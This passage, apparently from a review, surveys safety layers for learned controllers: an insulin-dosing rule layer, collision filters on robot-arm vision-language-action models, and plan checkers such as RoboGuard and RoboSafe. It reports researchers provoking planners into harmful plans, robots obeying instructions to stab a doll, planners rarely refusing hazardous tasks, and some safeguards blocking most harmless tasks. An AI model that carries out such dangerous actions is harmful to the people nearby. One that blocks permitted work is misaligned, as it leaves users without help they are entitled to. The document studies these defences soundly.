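In the insulin system that Zhang and colleagues tested, a planner uses a learned glucose model every five minutes to compare possible doses over the next hour. If the chosen dose is outside the range of 0 to 3 units or differs from the previous dose by more than 0.75 units, a rule layer changes it to the nearest dose that meets both limits.

On ten virtual patients, glucose was in range for an average of 77.6% of the time and below 70 mg/dL for 3.8%, within the clinical target of 4%. For the worst-affected fifth of patients, however, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 11% of the time, or about 2.6 hours a day. When 5% of sensor readings went missing at random, this rose to 37.4%, or about nine hours a day.

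The rule layer worked as designed throughout. In the analysed run, it changed every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.665 units. But it limits only the dose, and patients need their glucose kept within limits. The virtual patients used about 46 units of insulin a day on average, which the dose limits would have allowed in under an hour and a half. The choice of policy still mattered within those limits. With a reinforcement learning policy called TD3 behind the same rule layer, patients spent 20 percentage points more of their time with low glucose.

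The limits were also the same for every patient, although the adolescents who fared worst were about twice as sensitive to insulin as the patients with stable glucose. When Zhang and colleagues set limits according to each patient's insulin sensitivity, average time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.8% to 3.2%, and the share of the planner's doses that the rule layer changed fell from 100% to 72%.

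## Robot experiments: rules that correct a learned model's movements

The limits in the insulin study capped each dose but could not keep glucose in range. A safety filter for a robot arm can guard against harm more directly, because a computer can estimate the distance between the arm and an object from camera images. Since late 2025, several research groups have applied such filters to the outputs of vision-language-action models and counted how often the arm still hits objects.

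### From a camera image to a corrected command

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called AEGIS, which several later studies use as their starting point. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" and a milk carton stands in the way. At the start of the task, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, names the one object that the arm is most likely to hit. An object detector then draws a box around the carton in the camera image. A program uses depth measurements to convert the pixels in the box into points in space, and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened sphere) around them. Another ellipsoid represents the robot's hand.

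Twenty times a second, the program looks for a plane that touches the hand's ellipsoid and has the whole obstacle on its far side. The barrier function *h* is the distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid, so the two shapes cannot overlap while *h* is positive. The filter then makes the smallest change to the model's command that satisfies the barrier condition described earlier, with *k* = 10. Under this condition, the gap can shrink at a rate of at most ten times its current size per second.

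Suppose the model commands the hand to move straight at the carton at 20 centimetres per second. When the gap is 5 centimetres, the speed limit is 50 centimetres per second, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. When the gap is 1 centimetre, the limit is 10 centimetres per second, so the filter halves the speed. The filter does not change sideways movement. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond, and the model needs no retraining.

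Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never touch the obstacle if the vision-language model has picked the right object and each ellipsoid completely encloses the thing it represents. AEGIS does not always meet these conditions. For example, before it fits the ellipsoid, it discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud to remove stray measurements, and some of those points may belong to the obstacle.

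### SafeLIBERO and the first results

LIBERO is a public set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with few obstacles. Hu and colleagues added everyday objects to 16 of the tasks, either close to the target or directly in the arm's path, to create 32 scenes called SafeLIBERO. Each policy makes 50 attempts per scene, or 1,600 in all, with the objects in different positions.

The benchmark's code records a collision if the obstacle moves by more than 1 millimetre, according to *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026). A collision doesn't end the attempt, so a robot can knock the carton over, deliver the bowl and still score a task success. To score a safe success, it must deliver the bowl without disturbing the carton.

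The test used π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. When the model could move the hand but not rotate it, AEGIS raised the share of attempts without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. With full commands, which include rotation, the share rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Agarwal later reran the full-command test with a different vision-language model, and the share was almost the same, at 69.25%.

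Task success rose too, from 50.9% to 68.1% with movement only and from 57.8% to 67.5% with full commands. Hu and colleagues explain that the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid or blocked the target object. Success fell only in the group of long tasks with full commands, from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Hu and colleagues did not report safe success, meaning success without a collision, but it can be bounded from their other figures. With movement only, 77.9% of attempts were free of collisions and 68.1% succeeded, so at least 46% did both. Without the filter, safe success was at most 18.7%. All these results come from simulation. The team also ran AEGIS on a physical arm, but presented those trials in a video without counts.

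### Moving hazards and the rest of the arm

AEGIS fits an ellipsoid to the obstacle only once and prevents collisions only for the hand. If someone then moves the obstacle, the filter still keeps the hand away from where the obstacle used to be. The forearm can also knock over an object that the hand has avoided.

Agarwal's filter addresses both problems. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one condition to the same calculation. A tracking program follows the hazard in the camera image and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid every five control cycles. Agarwal tested the filter in simulation under six conditions, ranging from a stationary hazard to one that slid 30 centimetres back and forth, with 624 attempts in each. On average, the filter reduced collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% of attempts and raised safe success from 29.35% to 50.43%. AEGIS had collisions in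 35.74% of the same attempts and safe success in 44.90%, though the difference in safe success between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

A filter that uses an out-of-date obstacle position can be nearly useless. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that move in ways meant to hinder the arm. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the unfiltered model had collisions in 76.3% of attempts. A filter that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it had collisions in 70.8%. The team's own filter, KNOWS, updated positions in every cycle and reduced collisions to 26.9%.

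KNOWS identifies obstacles by reading an attention head, a small part of the robot model's own network that assigns weights to different regions of the image. One such head reliably indicated the object that the arm was reaching for, and KNOWS treats every other object as an obstacle. Reading the head takes less than a millisecond. A vision-language model took more than a second to answer on Agarwal's computer, which is too slow for naming the hazard again in every cycle.

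Agarwal also tested the multi-link filter on a small physical tabletop arm, with four attempts at each of four tasks, while a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without. It must therefore have completed the task without touching the hazard in 8 to 11 attempts with the filter, and in 2 to 5 without. The benefit looks real, but 16 attempts are too few to estimate its size well. Three contacts in 16 are compatible with a true contact rate from about 4% to 46%.

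In theory, the five conditions keep every guarded part of the arm away from the hazard. This guarantee assumes that the hazard doesn't move, that its shape and the arm's position are known exactly, that the arm starts in a safe state, that a safe command is always available, and that the filter acts continuously. Agarwal explains under "Guarantee scope" that the working system relaxes these assumptions. It estimates the hazard's shape from camera images, holds each command for a whole cycle, and only approximates how the wrist and forearm move when the hand does. It also updates the hazard's position only four times a second. At the test speed of 5 centimetres per second, the hazard can move more than a centimetre between updates, and the calculation has no term for that movement.

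If no command satisfies all five conditions, the system logs the problem and carries out the model's original action. Because the filter offers no protection in that case, Agarwal describes the drop in collisions as an empirical result. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm instead, which is a better fallback unless the obstacle is moving towards the arm.

### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

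Suppose every demonstration in the training data shows the hand travelling 10 centimetres above the table. A filter that lifts the hand to 25 centimetres to clear a carton gives the model a camera view that was not in its training data. The model may then miss the target or move the arm off course. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS cause such failures when it pushed the arm higher than in the training data. The theorem by Oh and colleagues does not cover filters added after training.

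In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a physical Franka arm and tried to solve it by changing the training data. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. The researchers trained two models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations for each task. In every training set, 50 demonstrations were ordinary, direct movements. Depending on the training set, the other 150 were more direct movements, varied routes with no obstacle present, or routes over and around an obstacle. The filter followed the AEGIS design. Each figure in the table shows safe success over 20 attempts.

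| Extra demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct routes | Off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct routes | On | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, no obstacle | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Routes around an obstacle | On | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The zeros in the top row mean that the arm hit the obstacle in every attempt, although it often finished the task. The filter prevented all these collisions, but π0.5 almost never finished the task with it on. When trained on more varied demonstrations, the same model finished most of the time with the same filter.

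The amount of training data was the same throughout, so the improvement came from variety. With 50 extra demonstrations of the sponge task instead of 150, π0.5 still reached 50% to 60% safe success when they were varied, compared with 5% when they took direct routes. Varied demonstrations of one task also helped with the other. When the researchers combined 100 sponge demonstrations that went around an obstacle with 100 direct drawer demonstrations, safe success on the drawer task was 65%.

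Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations the filtered robot will encounter, if the new demonstrations resemble those situations more than the old ones do. Engineers cannot check this condition in advance, because those situations depend on the model, the filter and the obstacles together.

*Braking along the planned path.* Another solution is to keep the arm on the path that the model planned. Many robot models output a short sequence of movements at a time. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), the filter turns this sequence into a smooth path and can only slow or stop the arm along it. A thousand times a second, the filter calculates everywhere the arm and nearby objects could be while the arm brakes. If the arm might hit something, the filter carries out the last stopping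 movement that passed this check. The model receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing or stopping the arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

In simulated tasks with a ball moving around on the table, the arm with path-consistent braking succeeded in 69% of attempts when it had to stop before any contact, and in 72% when it could touch the ball gently. With a barrier filter that steered it off the path, it succeeded in 4%. A physical arm also performed three tasks close to people: sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and feeding someone with a fork. In these tasks, success was 37% higher with braking than with filters that change the path. The safety proof assumes known limits on sensor error and on how fast people and objects can move.

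Braking works when the obstacle eventually goes away. Huang and colleagues point out that if a carton stands permanently between the hand and the bowl, the arm stays stopped in front of it. A filter that steers the arm around the carton could finish the task, but only if the model can handle the detour.

*SafeLoop* (2026) presents a wrapper that moves the arm back when the risk becomes too high, so that the model can try again. In simulation over 24 tasks with the model OpenVLA-OFT, hazards involving the robot's body fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while success barely changed (67.7% to 68.2%).

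### Protecting the whole arm and what it holds

A rule that names a single hazard leaves every other object unprotected. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) divide the workspace into small cubes and use depth sensors to mark which are occupied. They then solve Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, to get a barrier function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. In two dimensions, the function would look like a rubber sheet pinned down along the obstacles' edges and pushed up from below.

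The filter checks this function at hundreds of points spread over the arm. When the arm picks up an object, the filter adds points around that object. It also has to ignore the object the arm is supposed to grasp, or it would keep the hand away from its target.

A fine grid covering the whole workspace takes too long to compute. With 1-centimetre cubes throughout a 2.4-metre-wide workspace, one update took about 262 milliseconds. The researchers therefore combine a coarse grid for the whole workspace with a fine one around the task, which takes 8.5 milliseconds to update.

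On SafeLIBERO, this filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS. Wilkinson and colleagues changed the rules for counting collisions and successes and gave AEGIS the correct name of each obstacle, so these figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. The whole-arm filter had only a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but its safe success rate was about the same (52.1% against 54.4%) because the additional collisions it prevented mostly became unfinished tasks. In some failures, the model tried to pick up the wrong object and the filter kept the hand away from it.

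The team also ran the filter on a physical Franka arm that put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way. The filter's barrier function stayed positive throughout the trial they describe, but they don't report how many trials they ran.

### Filters that are themselves learned

The specification gap also affects filters, because nobody has a formula for a rule such as "don't spill the coffee". Some researchers therefore train a network to estimate whether an action is safe.

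Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter to follow written constraints such as "avoid the milk box". The filter takes in camera images and the constraint, and estimates how low the level of safety will fall after an action. If the estimate is too low, the filter searches for a safer action close to the original. In simulation, with 50 scenes per task, collisions fell from 76% to 46% when the robot had to grab a block and from 84% to 72% when it had to wipe a table. Success rates fell much more, from 100% to 40% for grabbing and from 62% to about 6% for wiping.

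Poor vision explains only part of this. When the researchers gave the filter the exact positions of all the objects, it still allowed collisions in 46% of grabbing attempts and 48% of wiping attempts. The filter was also less reliable with unfamiliar objects. In a separate test where the robot headed straight for the forbidden object, it allowed collisions with familiar objects in 26% of grabbing attempts and with unfamiliar ones in 52%.

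Such a filter also needs examples of failure, labelled by a person or a model. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could label failures from single images. The most accurate overall, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the failures. A labelling model that misses failures would train the filter to allow them, though newer models may miss fewer.

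*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) reports much better figures for a learned filter with a different purpose. In this paper, "safe" means that the robot is likely to finish its task. The filter scores whether the target is in view, whether it looks as it did in training, and whether the hand could grasp it well. A network trained on about 500 simulated attempts per task, about 40% of which failed, predicts the lowest combined score over the rest of the attempt. If the prediction is negative, the filter adjusts the command in small steps until the prediction becomes positive.

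On a physical arm, adding the learned filter raised the success rate from 20–25% to 100% in two tasks, with 50 attempts per condition. Some of the reported percentages for the unfiltered policy don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 50, so the exact counts are uncertain. The result holds only while objects stay within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations. The study didn't measure collisions, so it shows that a learned filter can correct an unreliable policy but not that it can enforce a constraint.

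### Training safety into the model

A model that had learned to avoid obstacles would need fewer corrections. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provoked unsafe behaviour in a vision-language-action model and then used safe reinforcement learning to reduce it. The approach suits hazards that no simple geometric formula can describe. But such methods usually limit violations only on average, as did the algorithms that Kwon and colleagues tested. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), this often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious.

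*ShieldVLA* trains the model to pursue its task where a learned estimate indicates that it is safe, and to recover where it is not. Across five benchmarks, this raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA and reduced the total penalty for violations by 57% on average, but did not eliminate violations.

Huang and colleagues tested how well π0.5 models that had learned varied routes avoided familiar and unfamiliar obstacles, with and without the filter. Without it, 65% to 80% of attempts were free of collisions when the obstacles were familiar, and 35% to 50% were when they were unfamiliar. With the filter on, all attempts were free of collisions in both cases. The filter prevented the collisions, while training mainly helped the model finish its task after a correction.

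### The price in task success

The table compares task success with and without a filter, whether or not the robot hit anything on the way.

| Experiment | Setting | Attempts per condition | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, full commands | Simulation | 1,600 | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation | 1,600 | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | Simulation | 800 | 69.4% | 69.1% |
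| Agarwal, six conditions | Simulation | 3,744 | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Römer and colleagues, braking | Simulation | 100 per task | 91% | 69–72% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, grabbing | Simulation | 50 | 100% | 40% |
| Huang and colleagues, GR00T, direct routes | Physical arm | 40 | 52.5% | 40% |
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5, direct routes | Physical arm | 40 | 37.5% | 5% |

How a filter affects a robot's success rate depends partly on whether collisions spoil the task. In SafeLIBERO they often do, so preventing them can make up for the failures that the filter causes. In the tests by Römer and colleagues and by Tabbara and colleagues, the unfiltered robot nearly always finished its task despite any collisions, so the filter could only lower its success rate. The effect also depends on how well the model performs when its movements are corrected. On the physical arm, the same filter eliminated nearly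 all of π0.5's successes but only about a quarter of GR00T's, and training on different demonstrations more than made up the loss for both.

Wilkinson and colleagues' filter raised the average success rate overall but lowered the rate from 49.5% to 39.0% in tasks that varied the object the robot had to pick up.

In Agarwal's results for stationary hazards, about 58 fewer attempts in every 100 had a collision when the arm's links were guarded. Safe successes rose by about 38, and attempts in which the robot avoided the hazard but didn't finish the task rose by about 20. So about a third of the prevented collisions were replaced by harmless failures. That is a good tradeoff when the hazard is a person's hand, but the benefit is less obvious when it is an empty carton.

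### Where the remaining collisions come from

Hu and colleagues attribute most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to camera errors. Agarwal measured the effect of these errors by replacing the camera estimates with exact data from the simulator on the hazard's shape and movement. When the hazard slid 30 centimetres and stopped, the filter had collisions in 22.4% of attempts with the camera estimates and 18.4% with the exact data. Better cameras would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of the collisions in this condition.

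Some of the remaining collisions probably involve parts that the filter does not guard. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards and exact data, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the hand reduced collisions from 21.9% to 14.4%, but the elbow and upper arm remained unguarded. Held objects may matter even more. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of their filter, collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. Agarwal's filter also leaves out held objects, which might help explain why the simulator recorded no contact between the robot and the hazard in about half of the collisions that remained with the filter on.

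Many of these collisions were also milder. Collisions with stationary hazards typically pushed the hazard about 15 centimetres without the filter and about 3 centimetres with the links guarded. A 3-centimetre push may not matter for a carton, but pushing a knife or a full cup that far could still do harm.

Mistakes in naming the hazard were rare but systematic. In 6 of 624 attempts, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong description of one object, and the filter guarded something else. These errors hardly changed the average, but a robot that works beside that object every day could repeat the mistake.

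Even Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, which covers the whole arm, could not protect against obstacles that the sensors did not detect or objects that slipped in the gripper. Some contacts were artefacts of the simulator, which gives objects simplified shapes that can extend beyond their visible surfaces. The researchers excluded contacts in which the visible shapes didn't touch and the obstacle didn't move, but such a contact could still disturb the simulated arm and lead to a real collision.

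The filter in Huang and colleagues' experiment prevented every collision in 240 attempts with familiar obstacles. Those tests nearly met the theorem's assumptions, with one stationary obstacle in the path of the hand. By the 3/*n* rule, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1.25%.

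## Robot experiments: written rules that check a plan before it runs

Many safety rules concern what objects are and how people use them, such as "do not hand scissors to a child" or "never leave a hot pan unattended". A collision filter can't enforce the scissors rule, because a robot arm can hand scissors to a small child without hitting anything. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* contrasts robots, which have to judge each action in context, with chatbots, which can usually treat a harmful request as dangerous in any context. For example, turning on a microwave is safe if there is soup inside but not if there is a metal fork.

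Robots that follow long instructions often use a language model, called a planner, to break the instruction into a list of steps that separate software then carries out. Planners seldom refuse dangerous requests. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), household agents rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions in SafeAgentBench, a simulated test with 750 tasks. But the planner produces the list before the robot moves, so a rule layer can check every step first.

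### From a sentence to a formula

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a rule layer of this kind called RoboGuard. The following invented example uses their method. A hospital robot has to warm some soup and bring a patient a glass of water, and the hospital has given it the rule "never leave a hot pan unattended". The planner proposes:

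1. goto(kitchen)
2. turn_on(stove)
3. goto(ward)
4. goto(kitchen)
5. turn_off(stove)

A second language model receives the rule, a list of the robot's possible actions and a map, which is a text file of places, the objects in them and the paths between them. This model never sees the user's instruction. It reasons about the rule step by step and writes a formula in temporal logic, the notation that shields also use:

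G( turn_on(stove) → ( !goto(ward) U turn_off(stove) ) )

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", the exclamation mark means "not", and U means "until". The rule means that at every point in the plan, if the robot turns on the stove, it must not go to the ward until it has turned the stove off.

An ordinary program then converts the formula into an automaton, a small table of states and the moves between them. This one has three states: "stove off", "stove on" and "rule broken". It starts in "stove off" and stays there after step 1. Step 2 moves it to "stove on", and step 3 moves it to "rule broken". No later step leads out of that state, so the plan still fails even though step 5 turns the stove off. The program accepts a plan only if the automaton ends in "stove off", so it rejects this one. A plan that fetched the water first would pass.

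If a plan passes, RoboGuard leaves it unchanged. If the plan fails, the published algorithm returns the safety formulas instead, so the robot follows the rules but does not carry out the plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output is always safe "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposes. Like the Simplex argument, the proof needs no assumption about the planner, but it does depend on the formulas, which a language model wrote.

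### How well RoboGuard worked

The researchers tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot with a planner based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. In simulated offices and an office park, they provoked the planner into proposing harmful plans. The robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it.

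The first figure describes a worst case. When the researchers simply asked for something harmful, the planner refused nearly every time even without RoboGuard, which reduced unsafe plans from 1.3% to 0.2%.

On the physical robot, provoked plans went ahead in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. By the formula for runs without failures, the true rate with RoboGuard could still be about 8%. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks, but most of these, such as counting the chairs in a room, carry little risk of breaking a rule, so they barely test whether RoboGuard blocks useful work that looks risky.

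Changing the rules takes only a few sentences of English. For an imagined disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added "do not obstruct first responders". Unsafe plans fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, and the robot still completed every harmless task. If the rules were hand-written formulas, an engineer would have to rewrite them for each new building.

### Translation errors

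The logic check is exact, so the unsafe plans that got through did so because formulas were missing or wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues found that the translating model struggled with rules about timing and with objects that have several uses, such as a hammer, which can be a weapon as well as a tool.

The reliability of the translation also depended on the model's settings. In the simulated office building, unsafe plans got through in 4.3% of trials when the model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas, and in 12.8% when it wrote them directly. When it wrote them directly with more random output, the figure rose to 25.7%. A faulty formula affects these rates only if it let through one of the tested unsafe plans.

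A formula can also look right and mean something else. The researchers' instructions to the translating model suggest this pattern for rules about blocking a place:

G( goto(exit) → F( !goto(exit) ) )

F means "at some later point". The pattern is meant to ensure that a robot eventually moves away after driving to an exit. Read strictly, it only requires a later step other than "go to the exit". A plan that drives to the exit and then reports "I have arrived" satisfies it, even though the robot is still blocking the door.

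The map is another source of error. An object detector fills it in from camera images, and the translating model receives only the object names. The name "pan_1" doesn't show that the pan is hot. If the detector labels a six-year-old "person_2", the model may not write a formula about scissors. Ravichandran and colleagues state that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly wrong one would cause safety failures. They add that temporal logic may not suit hazards that depend on how the robot moves, such as its speed or balance.

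### Rules about order, and plans that repair themselves

In the soup example, RoboGuard would reject the whole plan because of one badly placed step. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a safeguard that can insert the missing step instead. At the start of a task, a model reads the instruction and writes rules of three kinds:

- a prerequisite, which must come before a risky action, such as taking the fork out of the microwave before turning it on;
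- an obligation, which must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on;
- an adjacency rule, which requires the second action to follow immediately.

Suppose the plan is to turn on the stove, pick up a knife and slice an apple. RoboSafe compares the recent steps with the obligation, inserts "turn off the stove" and then returns to the original plan. The limit counts steps, and a single step such as slicing an apple might take a robot ten seconds or five minutes, so the limit doesn't bound how long the stove stays on.

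A separate check runs before each action. The model lists the visible objects, retrieves similar past cases from memory and writes a short condition in code, for example that the robot is not holding a knife, fork or hammer. The computer runs this code and blocks the action if it detects a risk.

The researchers tested six setups on SafeAgentBench with three types of planner, all based on GPT-4o. Poex puts safety rules in the planner's instructions. AgentSpec uses rules people wrote in a formal language. GuardAgent is a general safeguard designed for software agents, and ThinkSafe uses a model to judge whether each action is harmful. The figures are averages over the three planners.

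| Safeguard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| Poex | 74.9% | 39.1% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

ThinkSafe stopped most hazardous tasks but also about three-quarters of the harmless ones. AgentSpec's hand-written rules rarely stopped harmless tasks, but they missed most hazards because they took too little of the context into account. RoboSafe stopped nearly as many hazardous tasks as ThinkSafe and nearly as few harmless ones as AgentSpec.

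RoboSafe had an advantage in this test because its memory started with eight examples from the same benchmark. GuardAgent also received eight examples and did much worse, so the examples alone do not explain the result. On long tasks, where the order of steps matters most, RoboSafe more than tripled the share of safe plans, but nearly two-thirds of the plans were unsafe. It also stopped a small physical arm in two demonstrations, which are too few to estimate a rate.

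The memory makes RoboSafe harder to verify. After each check, the system stores the new condition for later use if its code ran without an error. Code that runs without an error can still express the wrong rule, and later checks may then copy it. The growing memory also changes the safeguard, so earlier test results become weaker evidence of how it will behave, as they do when a policy is retrained.

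### Models that judge without logic

A model can also check an instruction directly against written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a robot constitution. The Google DeepMind team generated many of its constitutions automatically. Given an ordinary photograph, a model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table. An image generator made the change, and the model wrote a rule to prevent the resulting harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A program then merged many of these rules. In some versions, a model searched for situations where a rule would give a bad result and amended the rule. For example, "Do not injure a human" needs an exception for surgery.

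The team tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions based on robot images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The score is the share of answers that match human judgments. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, scored 83.6% without a constitution and 87.7% with a constitution of 128 rules (about 298,000 characters). The long constitution did no better than a two-line one of 929 characters, which scored 88.8%. Part of the gain from using a constitution may come from the wording of the question. Without one, the model was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider a more ambiguous question than whether it breaks a written rule.

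Direct judgment is flexible because nobody has to list the robot's actions or express the rule in logic. It can cover rules such as "pass objects respectfully", which has no obvious formula. But it is less repeatable. In one live demonstration, the model correctly allowed a person to cut a banana with a knife, but in another it forbade this because it classed the banana as a "fragile item". Checking the same plan against a formula gives the same result every time, and an engineer can read the formula to find out why. RoboGuard is repeatable in this way only after a model has translated the rules into formulas, since the model may write different formulas when the map changes. Sermanet and colleagues state that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that require safety guarantees.

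*Physical limits in images.* A clear rule does not help if the model cannot tell which objects it covers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of ASIMOV. Models received a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and had to point to the objects in an image that the robot could handle. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. By contrast, the three best models identified the likely injury from written descriptions 92.3% of the time on average. Two of the three scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower on video.

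Giving the models more time to reason generally reduced violations, and so did training. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on only 200 extra examples, in which every object was listed and checked against the rule, and it had a lower violation rate than any of the major models they tested.

Newer models do better on such tests. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model, released in July 2026, outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following physical limits. In November, DeepMind tested whether models refuse unsafe requests that are worded misleadingly. Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the decisions of DeepMind's newest robot system, scored 99.5% and ER 2 scored 82%, according to Infobae. UA.News gives their scores as 98.8% and 73.5%.

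A model that scores well on safety questions may still obey dangerous instructions when it controls a robot. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* reports 300 trials by the group RoboHarm, which gave three systems plainly dangerous instructions and let them decide whether to refuse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 times to stab a lifelike doll, but refused only once in its 80 other trials, which included pushing a screwdriver into a toaster. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused only once in 20 trials to stab the doll. Both models completed the toaster task only about a third of the time because the robot arm was too clumsy, and that protection will disappear as robots improve.

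The *Taxonomy* paper describes a similar gap in results from an older benchmark, AGENTSAFE, where even models that were good at recognising hazards rejected almost no hazardous instructions. This supports using a separate check only for whether a plan is safe, since a model carrying out a task may never assess its safety.

### Errors that build up over a long task

A plan can pass every check and still become unsafe while the robot carries it out. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, explains that a small early mistake can go unnoticed until the robot later makes contact with an object or person.

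Suppose a robot makes porridge for a patient with a nut allergy, and its detector labels a jar of almond butter "honey". The plan lists honey and no nuts, so it satisfies the rule against serving nuts. The robot then stirs in a spoonful and carries the bowl to the bed. Each step matches the plan, and the harm occurs only when the patient eats. Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If errors are independent, a robot that succeeds at 98% of steps completes only 67% of 20-step tasks without a mistake.

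Repeating the check during the task helps when the robot has learned something new. In one of RoboGuard's physical trials, the map was empty at first, so no formula restricted the robot's movements. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot from driving into them. But checking the porridge plan again would not help while the jar's label stayed wrong.

Kim and colleagues warn that making one part safer does not make the whole system safe. They distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and experimental results, so RoboGuard's theorem and its 2.3% result are different kinds of evidence. The theorem covers every possible plan but only relative to the formulas, so it leaves out translation errors. The 2.3% result includes those errors, but only for the plans and places tested. Kim and colleagues' survey also found little formal support for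 long tasks that involve contact with objects, and few safety benchmarks designed for such tasks.

### What evidence an action should need

Or (2026) uses the term "runtime action authorization" for the decision to let a model's proposal become a physical movement. Or's *Silent Failures in Physical AI* is a literature review and reports no experiments. Or also founded and runs a company, STATE16. The review proposes that a system check four conditions before it acts:

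- its information about the surroundings is reliable;
- the robot can physically perform the action;
- the action respects the rules of the task and the place;
- investigators could later reconstruct why the system allowed it.

The list excludes the model's own confidence because a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. RoboGuard mainly addresses the third condition. It also helps with the fourth, since the translating model records its reasons next to each formula. But it assumes the map is correct and does not test whether the robot can perform a step.

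In Or's example of the first condition, a warehouse robot has to move to a pallet at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop with a safety margin, but something blocks part of its view, so it can rely on only 0.8 metres of free space. A check on the instruction's meaning passes it, because moving to a pallet is harmless. A collision filter may pass it too, if it uses an old map that shows the aisle as clear. The software keeps running normally while the robot acts on false information, which Or calls a silent failure.

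Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but together they can prevent accidents. This works best when the layers have different weaknesses. If the plan check and the collision filter both rely on the same map, one error in the map can cause both to fail.

A plan check can reduce this risk as robust filters do, by assuming the worst case that the sensor readings allow. A robot that cannot tell whether the stove is on would then have to treat it as on. This makes the robot less flexible, because checks can also block good actions. In Or's scheme, an action must pass all seven checks. If each check wrongly blocked 2% of good actions, independently of the others, the robot would lose about 13% of them.

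A check that can do more than approve or reject a plan blocks less useful work. Or's scheme also lets the system modify an action, switch to a fallback or refer the decision to a person. The *EmbodiSafety* (2026) benchmark tests whether models choose well among six responses, including asking a question, adding a safety condition, recovering from a failure and calling for help. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), measures whether a model can refuse unsafe steps, predict whether a task is possible and ask for human help when it is unsure. Asking for help makes the robot safer only if the person asked can see what the robot has missed.

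## Experiments on human supervisors
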